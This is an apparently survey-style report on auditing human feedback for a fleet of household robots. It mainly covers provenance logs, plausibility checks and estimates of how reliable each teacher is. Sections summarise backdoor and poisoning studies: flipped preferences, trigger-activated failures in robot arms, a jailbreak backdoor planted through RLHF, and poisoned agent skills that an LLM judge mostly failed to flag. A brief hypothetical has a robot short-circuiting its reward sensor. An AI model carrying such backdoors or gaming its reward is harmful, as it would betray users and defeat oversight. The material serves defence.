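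They also give conditions under which no small set of flips can work. Let G be the size of the push that the attacker needs, after any allowance for missing the target slightly, and B the largest push that one flip can give. Let μ measure how closely the two most similar pushes line up, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for the same direction. No set of K flips can succeed if

G² > B² × (K + μ × K × (K − 1))

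If G is four times B, the condition rules out every attack with up to 15 flips when μ is 0, up to seven when μ is 0.2, and up to three when μ is 1. Varied comparisons therefore make a dataset harder to poison with a few flips. But a single pair of near-identical comparisons brings μ close to 1, and a fleet that does the same chores every day would produce many such pairs. An auditor would also have to guess the attacker's target policy to calculate G. The guarantee applies to policies that are simple functions of fixed features. It does not carry over to a VLA, because the effect of a flip there changes as the network learns.

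An attacker gains a further advantage when a fleet keeps collecting preferences. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues analysed a learner that asks people for comparisons while it learns. As in the fading attacks on rewards, the attacker only makes behaviour other than the target look worthless, so it has less to falsify as the learner settles on the target. The learner also stores its reward estimates and asks people only when the reward models that remain plausible disagree. Early false answers may therefore prevent later questions that would have exposed them.

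An early test of the whole process used language models. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, added a secret word to some conversations and labelled the harmful answer as the better one. Mislabelling 0.5% of the conversations (212) cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the harmless answer from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Accuracy on ordinary conversations stayed about the same even with 10% false labels.

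The finished language model was harder to corrupt. The attacker had to falsify about 5% of the labels, because in the second stage the reward model scores new answers from the policy, which the attacker can't choose or label. Rando and Tramèr found that a smaller share was enough when training made more passes over the data or when the attacker targeted a single topic. This is a reason not to apply the 5% figure to robots, since an attacker might care about only one object at one sink. A robot's reward model can probably also pass its usual accuracy test and still be wrong in the one situation that the attacker chose. The Bradley–Terry arithmetic applies to robots too, but none of these preference studies used a robot.

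### A few bad demonstrations

Someone who controls the arm can demonstrate behaviour the robot has never tried, and imitation learning will train the robot to copy it. RECAP increases this risk by marking every action in an operator's correction as good.

Several experiments have tested altered demonstrations on physical robots. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered five of the demonstrations used to train two commercial arms to sort and pack small parts. The table compares their results with those from two VLA studies, *State Backdoor* and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*. In all three studies, the robot was meant to work normally until it encountered a trigger.

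| Experiment | Altered share | Success without the trigger | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, two industrial arms | 10% | 8 to 10 of 10 attempts | The intended failure in 8 to 10 of 10 attempts |
| *State Backdoor*, a low-cost arm, five tasks, five policies | 10% | At most 3.7 percentage points below a clean policy | Failure in 89.5–98.3% of attempts |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, one arm, four tasks | About 1%, or two per task | 60.0%, against 62.5% for a clean policy | Failure in 72 of 80 attempts |

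Ordinary tests would probably miss all of these. The gap between 60.0% and 62.5% is two attempts out of 80. An auditor would need about 1,800 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 87%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. In the industrial study, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues give no success rate for a policy trained only on clean data, so their figures show that the poisoned robots still worked well, but not whether poisoning made them less successful.

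Safety monitors may also miss the problem. Many check whether a movement stays within limits on speed, force and joint position. A robot can stay within all these limits while smoothly dropping a part or putting it in the wrong box.

The attackers in these experiments had different powers. Li and colleagues distinguish attackers who can interfere with the training process from those who can only alter the data. An operator with a stolen account in the invented fleet could only alter data, like the attackers in the industrial study and *State Backdoor*. The attacker in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* also controlled how the network was trained, and so more closely resembles an outside firm that tunes a customer's model.

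That difference matters most when the attacker wants the robot to do something specific. In the physical tests in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, the robot completed the attacker's task instead of its own in 46 of 80 attempts. The team also simulated two earlier attacks that mixed the same 1% of altered demonstrations into ordinary training. With the better of these, the robot completed the attacker's task only 15.5% of the time on average, yet both made it fail its own task in 70–94% of episodes, depending on the model. A few bad demonstrations can thus spoil a task much more easily than they can replace it with another. The earlier attacks were also easier to notice, because they lowered the robot's success rate without the trigger by about nine percentage points on average, compared with about four for the new one.

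Further training on clean data did not reliably remove the behaviour. On the industrial arms, the attack still worked in three or four of five attempts after such training. In simulation, 5,000 further steps on clean data lowered one VLA's success rate on the attacker's task from 86.4% to 73.4%, and on ordinary tasks from 95.2% to 90.2%. In both cases, the teams continued training a network that had already learned the bad behaviour. If the auditor can find the altered demonstrations, removing them and retraining from a clean checkpoint, as RECAP's design allows, should work better.

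All three experiments altered demonstrations, and none altered the corrections operators make when they take over a robot during deployment. RECAP trains its policy on both, so altered corrections could plausibly do similar harm. The percentages are a poor guide to how many altered corrections that would take. Ten per cent meant five demonstrations on the industrial arms and about ten per task in *State Backdoor*, while a fleet may have thousands of recordings of one task. But corrections often show rare situations, where a handful of altered ones could be enough, as with false rewards.

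### How a comment becomes a lasting rule

Some systems learn by writing notes instead of retraining a network. A language model reads comments and records of past work, then writes summaries or reusable instructions, often called skills, for later tasks. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) considers robots that revise their notes about a home each night and use them during the day to decide where to look for things. False feedback that gets into such notes can change what a robot does without changing its policy network.

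Most of the evidence on false written lessons comes from software agents that work with text. Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, studied a system that attempts training tasks, compares its results with reference answers and edits a written skill after failures. Their attacker supplied false reference answers for tasks that contained a marker. To have a lasting effect, the false lesson had to pass several stages:

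1. A language model notices the pattern and proposes an exact rule.
2. The rule survives when the system merges the proposed edits and keeps only the highest-ranked ones.
3. The edited skill scores higher than the old one on a separate validation set.
4. The rule survives later edits and affects new tasks.

When the agents answered short questions and 30% of the training answers were false, the rule passed every stage in all three runs. Each final skill gave the attacker's answer to all 200 marked questions and to none of the 200 clean ones. In the one run with a matching comparison, the poisoned skill answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly, and a clean skill answered 171 correctly.

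When the agents edited spreadsheets, no exact rule lasted in any of the three runs. The language model tended to turn the attacker's specific instruction into a general one, and the limit on edits removed some of the exact rules that the team got it to write. A comment such as "always put the blue mug on the left burner" may fail in the same way if it is summarized as "put mugs away carefully", which omits the harmful detail.

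A clean validation set helps keep false rules out, but it doesn't always succeed. With ten false answers among 100 training questions, the false rule never replaced the old skill when the validation answers were correct, but it did in each of three runs where 5–20% of the validation answers were also false. In the larger runs, it passed even an entirely clean validation set. Koh and colleagues found that a false rule with no effect on validation questions can enter along with a useful edit, because the system scores the edited skill as a whole. Testing each edit separately would make it harder for a false rule to enter this way.

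Deleting the false rule from the final skill stopped the behaviour in the run tested. This is an advantage over a neural network, which has no sentence to delete. But deleting the feedback that produced the rule may not be enough. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, planted harmful records in the history of text agents that turn past work into skills. The resulting skills led to violations in ten of 25 test tasks. After the team deleted the original records, eight violations remained. The skills were in a separate library, which the deletion did not touch.

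The skills also looked less harmful than the records. A language model acting as a judge flagged 98.5% of the harmful records but only 11.4% of the skills that one system derived from them. This was partly because the skills had harmless-sounding names and descriptions. In a sample of skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when given only their contents and 10.0% when also given their names and descriptions. Some of the drop from 98.5% to 11.4% may also be correct, since each record yielded about four skills and some of these may have been harmless.

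These results come from a single language model, and Ying and colleagues counted violations with automatic detectors instead of letting the agents act on live services. They recommend linking every skill to the records behind it, so that deleting a record prompts a review of the skills linked to it. The invented fleet would need the same links between customers' comments and the robots' notes.

A robot can learn a lasting bad rule without an attacker's involvement. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that learn to handle blocks and keep notes on what works. Some did worse after 30 hours of experience than at the start, perhaps because of false beliefs in their notes. One had recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The mistakes differed from agent to agent, so a fleet's operator could look for them by comparing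 the robots' notes.

A true comment can also produce a rule that is too broad. Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found that when users asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the agents later skipped it in simulated high-stakes tasks. In the invented fleet, a customer might tell a robot to stop asking before it moves the cushions, and the robot might then move a hot pan without asking. A check for false feedback would pass the comment because it is honest. *MemForm* (2026), a set of tests for language agents, distinguishes among false notes, false evidence that leads an agent to write its own bad note, and lessons that an agent applies too widely. An auditor would have to compare each note with the original comment to catch lessons applied too widely.

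Robots can depend heavily on a stored history of their task. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) tested two robot policies that use such a history. With their own history restored, one policy succeeded in all 48 attempts and the other in 47 of 48. With a history that pointed to the wrong target, all 96 attempts failed because the robots went for that target. The experimenters replaced the history directly, so the test shows what a false memory can do once it is in place, but not how easily false feedback could create one.

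Keeping the original observations makes bad notes easier to correct. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, access to past sightings helped robots find objects. When someone fell ill again and an old routine returned, methods that kept the history did better than those that kept only summaries. The company in the invented example could also use past observations to rewrite a bad note, but it would first have to remove any false records, or the language model might write the same note again.

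## Recording where feedback came from and checking it against the robot's log

Before a company can remove a false record, it has to find the record and whatever the robots learned from it. This requires knowing each feedback item's provenance: who or what produced it, on which device, when, and what anyone has done to it since. The audit's first step is to record this information. In the second step, a program or a person compares the item's content with the robot's log. Both steps take place as items arrive, before any training.

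### Step one: what to store

Security agencies already recommend provenance records for AI data. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the United States and its allies, lists digital signatures and provenance tracking among its general measures. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, developers should also keep detailed records of how they obtained, processed and modified the data, and track changes in a signed ledger that allows additions but no deletions. The guidance is not specific to robots, so a robot company has to choose its own fields. The invented fleet might store these:

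| Field | Use in the audit |
|---|---|
| Item number and a digital fingerprint of the recording | Detecting altered or swapped video and logs |
| Robot, software version and policy version | Grouping items that share a fault |
| Calibration version of joints and cameras | Knowing which physical pose a joint reading stands for |
| The person's account, role and controls | Finding everything that came from one person |
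| What the person could see | Spotting actions that depended on something outside the robot's view |
| Times of recording, labelling and upload | Spotting labels that came faster than anyone could watch the video |
| Commanded and measured motion | Separating the policy's choices from hardware faults |
| Source, such as a robot log or a human correction | Keeping different kinds of evidence apart |
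| Every later change, with the old value | Tracing relabelling and trimming |
| Notes, skills and models that used the item | Tracing its effects after its removal |

The calibration field can determine whether old data is usable. Each joint has a sensor with a zero position, and if that zero is off by a few degrees, the same reading corresponds to a different pose. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a team at Maniformer, a company that collects and sells robot data, trained policies on 100 demonstrations of passing a test tube from one arm to the other and inserting it in a rack. The team added fixed errors to the joint readings in some demonstrations. With 25 clean demonstrations and 75 faulty ones, the policy succeeded in 66.7% of attempts at the delicate part of the task, about the same as with clean data only (63.3%). Without clean demonstrations, success fell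 to 26.7%, or to 20% when the errors cancelled out on average. When the robot running the policy had the wrong zero, all 30 attempts failed.

A company can therefore keep some badly calibrated data if it also has demonstrations that match the robots now in use. It can identify the matching demonstrations only if it recorded the calibration version. The experiment used artificial errors and 30 attempts per mixture, so the exact percentages matter less than the large gap between having some matching data and having none.

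### Signatures and tamper-evident logs

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one pixel of a video changes its hash. The robot signs the hash with a secret key, ideally stored in a chip that never releases it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the robot's key signed the recording and that nobody has altered the recording since. The person who supplies the label signs it with a separate key, because the robot's signature does not cover a label added later.

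To detect deleted items, the company needs a log in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, because signatures alone do not show that an item is missing. If someone removes or changes an entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. An employee who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the company should give the latest hash to an outsider every day.

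*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an Internet standard for logs of this kind. Someone signs a statement about an object and submits it to a service. The service checks the statement against its admission rules, adds it to the log and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains the statement. Anyone with the service's public key can verify the receipt without contacting the service. If the log arranges its hashes as a tree, the proof for one of the invented fleet's 10,000 weekly items needs at most 14 hashes, because a tree with 14 levels of branching can hold 16,384 items.

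The standard's examples come from software, but its design allows statements about other goods. It also suits feedback that people revise. When a labeller changes "failure" to "success", the company adds a new signed statement about the same item and leaves the old one in place. An auditor can then look for accounts that often reverse other people's labels.

### Keeping the sources apart

Liu and colleagues recommend separating four kinds of records before using them for updates: logs of what the robot did, human corrections, simulated attempts and trusted validation records. They give no procedure for doing this. In the invented fleet, each kind could have its own storage and list of accounts allowed to write to it.

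A contractor who labels attempts should not be able to edit the robot's log, because the labels are checked against it. Simulated attempts need a separate store because one faulty simulator can produce thousands of items with the same error, and the company may want to withdraw them all at once. Trusted tests need the strictest protection, because false answers in them can allow a false lesson to be accepted, as in Koh and colleagues' experiments on written skills.

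### A market in data of unclear origin

The trade in robot training data shows how quickly the record of where data came from can be lost. Huang (黄, 2026), in *数采商眼里的具身智能* ("Embodied AI as a data dealer sees it"), reported for the Chinese business magazine Caijing on a dealer who manages more than a thousand collectors. Many are shopkeepers and other workers who wear cameras on the job. Robot makers and model companies buy the recordings to train their models.

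Contracts usually forbid resale, but the dealer said the ban was hard to enforce: "You sell it once, he can sell it five times." Anyone in the chain of subcontractors can copy a memory card before delivery, so the dealer built a head-mounted camera that encrypts recordings and uploads them directly. Some collectors placed a second camera beside the client's device and kept its video for themselves. Others tied two phones together with a rubber band.

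Traders call recordings with unclear origins and rights "black data". Some sell for as little as 3 yuan an hour, compared with 15 to 20 yuan for ordinary single-camera recordings. One dealer, who pays shops at least 30 yuan an hour, argues that recordings with single-digit prices are mostly resold copies or leftovers from subcontracting. But the ordinary price is also below what this dealer pays, so a low price is a reason to check where a recording came from, but doesn't prove it was copied.

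Huang relies largely on this one dealer, who appears under a pseudonym and admits signing a contract worth millions of yuan under which nobody delivered any goods. Peng (彭, 2026), in *机器人低质数据泛滥* ("Low-quality robot data is everywhere"), provides some confirmation. Yao Maoqing, the chairman of the company behind the Maniformer study, told reporters that some sellers resell data cheaply after the first sale. Yao also confirmed a rumour that one buyer of a million hours of data had found only 10–20% usable, and blamed repetitive recordings and collectors who did not ask what buyers needed. Yao's company competes with the cheap sellers, so Yao has an interest in criticising them.

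Before paying for recordings, some robot makers now use a program to check for duplicates of ones they already own. Neither report describes how well this works. Comparing hashes would find only exact copies, since recompressing a video changes its hash. To match two recordings of the same movements made with two phones, a program would have to recognise the same hands and movements from a slightly different angle, and the buyer would already have to own one of the recordings.

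The invented fleet would need such a check on both its own feedback and any it buys. Ten copies of one correction count roughly as much in training as ten separate corrections. If a copy of a trusted test gets into the training data, the policy may pass that test without having learned the task.

Each of the rubber-banded phones could sign its own recording, and both signatures would be valid. A signature shows which key signed a file, but not whether the signer had the right to sell it or whether its content is true. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a signature can still verify after the signed information has turned out to be unreliable, and that a transparent log makes dishonest issuers accountable but does not stop them. A contractor who watches a mug fall and enters "success" from an authorised account creates a false record with a valid signature. If someone discovers it, the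 auditor can use the log to find everything else from that account, but finding the first false record requires checking its content.

### Step two: is the recording complete and plausible?

In *PUPPET*, Vats, Groshev and colleagues (2026) developed automatic checks for recordings of remotely controlled robots. They found no established standard for such checks and wrote six families of rules themselves. The table's right-hand column adapts these rules to the invented kitchen.

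| Rule family | PUPPET flags a recording when | Example in the invented kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Required files, sensor channels or samples are missing | There is no wrist-camera video |
| Continuity | More than 50% of a required data stream or 90% of the gripper positions are missing, or there is a gap of over one second | The log breaks off as the mug leaves the gripper |
| Object tracking | In a successful attempt, the object's path is under 2 cm, or it moves under 5 mm in every direction | A mug labelled "on the rack" never left the counter |
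| Robot motion | The gripper, arm or torso moves less than the task requires, or a joint moves too jerkily | The gripper never closed |
| Outside help | A technician gave more than two minor kinds of help or any major help after the practice attempt, or the notes on this conflict | The customer straightened the mug during an "unaided" attempt |
| Consistency | Repeated attempts differ too much in duration, path length, gripper movement or jerkiness | One attempt took three times as long as the others |

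A recording fails outright only if it is unusable, such as when required files are missing. Recordings with other problems go to a person for review, which is similar to quarantine in a feedback audit.

Thirty people used a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm, to move a plastic cylinder from a table to a shelf. Each did this three times in the room, three times from camera images on a monitor and three times in a virtual-reality copy of the laboratory. Every attempt succeeded, so the team could not use success labels to tell good recordings from poor ones. Only 66.0% of the recordings from the monitor sessions and 85.6% of those from virtual reality passed all the rules.

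Missing or faulty data explains only part of the monitor sessions' low score. In those sessions, 34% of the recordings did not pass. Almost motionless object tracks affected 5.6% of the recordings, missing object data 6.7% and long gaps 3.3%, so these problems account for at most 15.6 of the 34 percentage points. Technicians also had to help more often in those sessions, which probably explains much of the rest.

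The object-tracking rule is the most useful for catching false success labels, because it compares the label with data the labeller did not enter. But every attempt in this study succeeded, so whenever the rule flagged a motionless cylinder, the tracking was wrong. An auditor who rejected every such item in the kitchen would sometimes discard a true label because of a bad sensor.

Missing object data never occurred in virtual reality. Vats and colleagues attribute this to the display, where users could see an object freeze or disappear when the tracking failed. A company could give its remote operators a similar live view of what the robot is recording, so they notice a fault while they can still repeat the attempt.

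The study covered one robot and one task, and the team chose the thresholds for that task. A motion-capture system tracked markers on the cylinder. Few mugs have markers, so in a home the fleet would have to estimate an object's movement from cameras, the width of the gripper and the load on the wrist. Nobody in the study tried to fool the rules, but a dishonest operator who knew about the 2 cm limit could do so by moving the mug 3 cm.

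### Can the robot see the reason for an action?

A complete recording of a correct action, with a true label, can still be bad training data. The Maniformer team placed a block outside the robot's initial view, and the task was to pick it up with the nearer hand. Operators demonstrated this in three ways, and the team trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on each set of demonstrations.

| Demonstration | Policy chose the correct arm | Policy completed the task |
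|---|---|---|
| Operator stands in the room and sees the block, but the robot's camera does not | 50% | 33% |
| Operator shares the robot's view but already knows where the block is | 53% | 40% |
| Operator shares the view and makes the robot lean over and look before choosing an arm | 100% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50%. Results improved because the robot's camera captured the block before the operator chose an arm. Sharing the robot's view was not enough, since operators who already knew the answer still reached for the block without looking. Peng's description of the study leaves out this middle condition, which makes the shared view seem more important than it was.

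Each figure comes from 30 attempts. The team's 95% confidence interval for the difference between the second and third conditions is 27 to 64 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The team tested this on only one task and one kind of model. A policy with a wider view or a memory of where things were might be less affected.

Corrections from customers are probably more likely than those from remote operators to depend on information the robot lacks, because a customer in the kitchen can see and hear things that the robot can't. An auditor could test for this by showing several people only what the robot had observed before the takeover and asking them what it should do next. If they can't tell, the correction probably depends on hidden information. This matters especially in RECAP, which marks all the actions in a correction as good.

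Maniformer also measures what happens when successful demonstrations contain pauses and detours. As the share of such demonstrations rose from 0% to 80%, the average wrist path grew by 21.5 cm in the demonstrations and by 19.4 cm in the trained policy, or about 90% as much. The policy's time per attempt rose from 25.3 to 32.6 seconds. The policy reproduced only about 45% of the increase in jerkiness.

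Checking path length and duration would catch many of these recordings. It could also flag the best demonstrations in the block experiment, because leaning over to look takes extra movement. A reviewer has to judge whether a detour gave the robot information it needed. Equipment delay may also make a recording longer. In a simulated reaching test with a 2 cm target, adding 200 milliseconds of delay raised the average time from about 13 to 26 seconds. The log should include the delay so that an auditor doesn't blame the operator for a slow connection.

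### Treating a correction as a claim

People also correct robots in words, for example by saying that the salt is in the other cupboard. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called GAVA that treats such a statement as a hypothesis and checks it against what the robot has observed. GAVA classes each claim as confirmed, contradicted or unknown. It accepts confirmed claims and rejects contradicted ones. If a claim is unknown, GAVA can accept it anyway, reject it, ask the speaker, or have the robot go and look.

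The choice depends on the expected cost. If p is the probability that the claim is true:

expected cost of accepting = (1 − p) × cost of believing a false claim

expected cost of rejecting = p × cost of dismissing a true claim

GAVA checks a claim by looking when that has a lower expected loss than accepting, rejecting or asking. In one example, someone claims that a saltshaker is in cabinet 2. With p at 0.5 and a loss of 1 for either mistake, accepting and rejecting each have an expected loss of 0.5. The loss is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking, so the agent goes to the cabinet. The closed door is not evidence either way, so the agent opens it, sees only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

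The agent can treat the saltshaker's absence as evidence only because it has a complete list of what is in the cabinet. Where it has no complete list, not having seen the saltshaker would leave the claim unknown. When Cheng and colleagues stopped the agent from using absence as evidence, it accepted true claims but never rejected a false one. All its decisions were correct, but it decided only half the cases. An auditor who reports how often the checks are right should also report how many items they left undecided.

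The tests used a text-only simulation of household tasks, with typed claims instead of speech. GAVA correctly judged all 972 claims, half of which were false. An agent that always looked did equally well, because the simulator supplied complete and accurate lists.

Cheng and colleagues then let GAVA estimate p from where objects had been in its training data, so that it could skip some checks. In a replication with 308 scenarios, GAVA made four mistakes, while a policy that accepted or rejected claims on those estimates alone made 32. GAVA also used less effort on actions and questions than when it treated every claim as equally likely to be true or false. Cheng and colleagues could not establish that going to look was better than asking the speaker when both methods used the same estimates and accounted for the speaker's reliability. The speakers were simulated and did not try to deceive.

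A deceptive speaker could exploit the estimates by telling plausible lies. In these later tests, the penalty was 6 units for a mistake and 1 for a simple look, so GAVA would accept a claim without looking once p exceeded 5/6, or about 83%. The invented fleet could set a much higher penalty for believing a false claim about a knife. If that penalty were 600 units, the robot would look unless p was above 99.8%.

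### One item through both steps

Item 6,204 in the invented fleet's week comes from robot 117, which had been told to "put the mug away". The customer took hold of the robot's arm as it approached the rack, guided it to a shelf and released the mug there. The customer said the rack was broken and marked the attempt a success.

In step one, the program finds valid signatures from the robot and the customer's account, and receipts for the recording and the label. The calibration is three days old. The program finds no duplicates. It files the item under human corrections and notes that the customer was in the room. So far there is no reason to hold the item back.

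In step two, the program finds no missing data and no gap longer than 0.2 seconds. The load on the wrist fell by 350 grams when the gripper opened over the shelf, and the last image shows the mug standing there. The log therefore supports the success label. But a reviewer who watches only the robot's video from before the takeover cannot see anything wrong with the rack. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether the customer's claim is true, and quarantines the item.

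That evening the robot moves its wrist camera to the side of the rack and photographs a bent leg, so the customer was right. The auditor still rejects the item for training, because the recording shows the arm turning away from a rack that looks sound from above, and a policy trained on it might start avoiding sound racks. The company stores the recording and asks an operator for a new demonstration in which the robot looks at the leg before choosing the shelf. If the leg had been straight, the auditor would also have rejected the item, and the false claim would have counted as evidence about the customer's reliability.

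### Why the audit needs independent evidence

The photograph settled the customer's claim because it came from a different camera position and did not depend on the customer's word. Watching the original video again would not have helped. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this for learners whose observed rewards may differ from the true ones.

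Their example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot can't tell from the observed rewards alone whether the shower reward is false. It might conclude that it is and bake cakes instead, but if any reward can be false, the cake reward may be the false one and the shower reward correct.

The proof assumes that every true reward r lies between 0 and 1 and that the learner observes a possibly distorted version of it. For any combination of true rewards and distortions, there is another in which each true reward is 1 − r and the distortion is adjusted so that the learner observes the same rewards, so it behaves the same way in both cases. Its expected true rewards in the two cases add up to 1 at each step, and a gain in one means an equal loss in the other. Any learner's worst-case shortfall from the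 best possible result is therefore at least half that of the worst learner.

Assuming that only a few situations have false rewards does not solve the problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two such situations in which a learner that accounts for this limit still does almost as badly as possible. The learner can observe each situation's reward only while in that situation, so it cannot cross-check the reward.

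The answer changes if the learner can observe the same reward from several places. If at most q places give false readings, observations from more than 2q places are enough to identify the true reward, because the true readings will form a majority. One observation from a place known to give true readings is also enough. If only one source could be false, two that agree must both be right, and a third is needed only if they disagree. In the invented fleet, the sources could be the operator's label, the load on the wrist and a photograph from another angle.

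This depends on an assumption about how many sources can be wrong, which can't be verified from the feedback alone. If all the sources are wrong in the same way, the learner sees what it would see if they were all right. Everitt and colleagues were considering faulty sensors, and they note that people who systematically misjudge a situation may require different assumptions. Ten contractors who label attempts from the same overhead camera should count as one source, because a mug leaning out of the camera's view will mislead all ten.

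## Estimating how reliable each human teacher is

Roboticists often use "teacher" for anyone who labels a robot's attempts, compares recordings of them or takes control of its arm. Teachers who rely on the same overhead camera can't see what it misses, but they differ in skill, attention and honesty. An auditor who can estimate how often each teacher is right can give the more accurate ones more weight when teachers disagree, and send more of the less accurate ones' work for review.

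### How good corrections are

RECAP accepts operators' corrections without checking them. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured how good such corrections are. Eight people who already knew how to teleoperate robots supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, and took over when they thought it was failing or making too little progress. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control.

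To judge the corrections, the team trained a strong reference policy for each task, with a value function that estimates how soon the robot will finish after any action. By this measure, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. On average, corrections made the remaining time to the goal 3.16 times as long as the best available action would have, compared with 1.91 times for full demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took control.

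These figures may somewhat understate how reliable the teachers are, because a learned value function can undervalue a sound but unusual approach. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often used a different strategy from the one the robot finally learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. The participants were also few and experienced, so the range of reliability among customers in their own kitchens could be quite different.

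People mostly took over after progress had stalled for a while, rather than after a single bad action. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume the robot's mistake came just before the takeover.

Corrections can be worse on a more complicated robot. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes a humanoid with dexterous hands. An operator in a virtual-reality headset has to match the robot's pose before taking over. Even skilled operators hesitated at first or pulled a hand back. A policy trained to imitate all the corrections did worse than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated too.

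The team then separated this opening hesitation from the recovery that followed, and used a value function to decide which actions to mark as good. Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard (20 attempts) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster (30 attempts). In a separate whiteboard test, treating the hesitation as part of the recovery cut success from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three successes in 20 attempts, but one that fits the other results.

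In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that people's consistency also varies within a task. Operators picked up a decorative knot in much the same way each time, but their movements differed widely when hanging it on a small hook. The team's method imitates people closely where they are consistent and relies more on reward where they are not. It reached 100% success on the knot task after an hour, while a method that only imitated corrections fell to 40% as it received more poor ones.

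Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average to push a T-shaped block into place, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. Their method held a success rate of about 74% across training runs with the two operators. Pure imitation averaged 63%, with a confidence range that extended down to 40%. With one run per operator, this shows only that skill can matter. Consistency is also an imperfect guide to quality, since an operator can repeat the same mistake every time, such as setting knives blade up.

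*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a correction as a preference for the human's action over the robot's, and gives the correction less weight once the value function rates the robot's current action as highly as the human's. An auditor could use the same comparison to see whose corrections usually help, as long as the value function didn't learn from the same people's false labels.

### Why a 50% error rate is the worst

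Suppose a teacher marks actions "right" or "wrong" and is correct with probability C. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, calculate how far a learner should believe the labels. If an action has d more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, then

probability that the action is good = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

With C at 0.8, two extra "right" labels raise the probability to 94%. With C at 0.55, they raise it to only 60%, and reaching 94% takes 14 extra labels. With C at 0.5, the probability stays at 50% no matter how many labels the teacher gives, because the answers are no better than coin flips. A teacher who is wrong 90% of the time is more useful if the auditor knows it, because the opposite answer is right 90% of the time.

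How much error a learner can tolerate depends on the training method. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), advice that was right 80% of the time left a simulated learner about as well off as no advice, while advice that was right 95% of the time worked almost as well as perfect advice. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) describes a method that learned from feedback with up to 40% errors. Griffith and colleagues told their learner the true value of C, the probability that feedback is correct, and the learner gained a little from feedback even when C was 0.55 in small versions of two video games. A company would therefore have to set a minimum accuracy for teachers based on its own training method.

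### Seeded items with known answers

The most direct way to estimate a teacher's accuracy is to mix in seeded items, whose correct answers the auditor knows, without telling the teacher which items are seeded. The answers come from a trusted set, a small collection of items that someone has checked independently.

Suppose a labeller in the invented fleet gets 16 of 20 seeded items right. Before seeing any answers, the auditor treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The average estimate after the test, or posterior mean, is then

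(16 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 17/22, or about 0.77

The labeller's true accuracy has a 95% probability of being between 0.58 and 0.92, so they are probably more accurate than a coin flip, but they could be mediocre or very good. With 80 correct answers out of 100, the range narrows to between 0.71 and 0.87.

Labellers with the same score of 16 out of 20 can make very different errors. One might recognise all ten successes but only six of the ten failures, and so label four in ten failures as successes in the data. The auditor should therefore estimate accuracy on successes and on failures separately, although each estimate then rests on only ten items.

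If 40 contractors label the invented fleet's recordings, giving each of them 20 seeded items takes about 27 hours of work in total, at two minutes an item. The items need to include difficult cases, such as a mug leaning on the rim, because everyone will do well on easy ones. The auditor should also replace the items regularly, since labellers talk to each other.

Corrections are harder to seed because the operator is controlling a live robot. The company could recreate a known mistake in a simulator and ask operators to take over from there. It would then need a way to score their movements, such as the reference value functions that Teegavarapu and colleagues used.

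### Weighing teachers who disagree

An auditor can use estimated accuracies to weight teachers' votes instead of counting them equally. Suppose a teacher with accuracy 0.9 calls an attempt good, and two teachers with accuracy 0.6 call it bad. Suppose also that good and bad were equally likely before the votes, so the prior odds are 1 to 1.

The first vote multiplies the odds of "good" by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each opposing vote multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

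1 × 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4

The odds are 4 to 1 that the attempt was good, although most of the teachers called it bad. If the first teacher were instead the labeller with an estimated accuracy of 17/22, the odds would be only about 1.5 to 1, and the auditor should probably quarantine the item.

The prior odds also matter. If 90% of the robot's attempts succeed, the odds of "good" start at 9 to 1, and a single "bad" from a teacher with an accuracy of 0.9 only lowers them to even. When the robot rarely fails, many isolated failure labels will therefore be false even if they come from good teachers, so they are worth having someone else check.

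### Estimating accuracy from agreement

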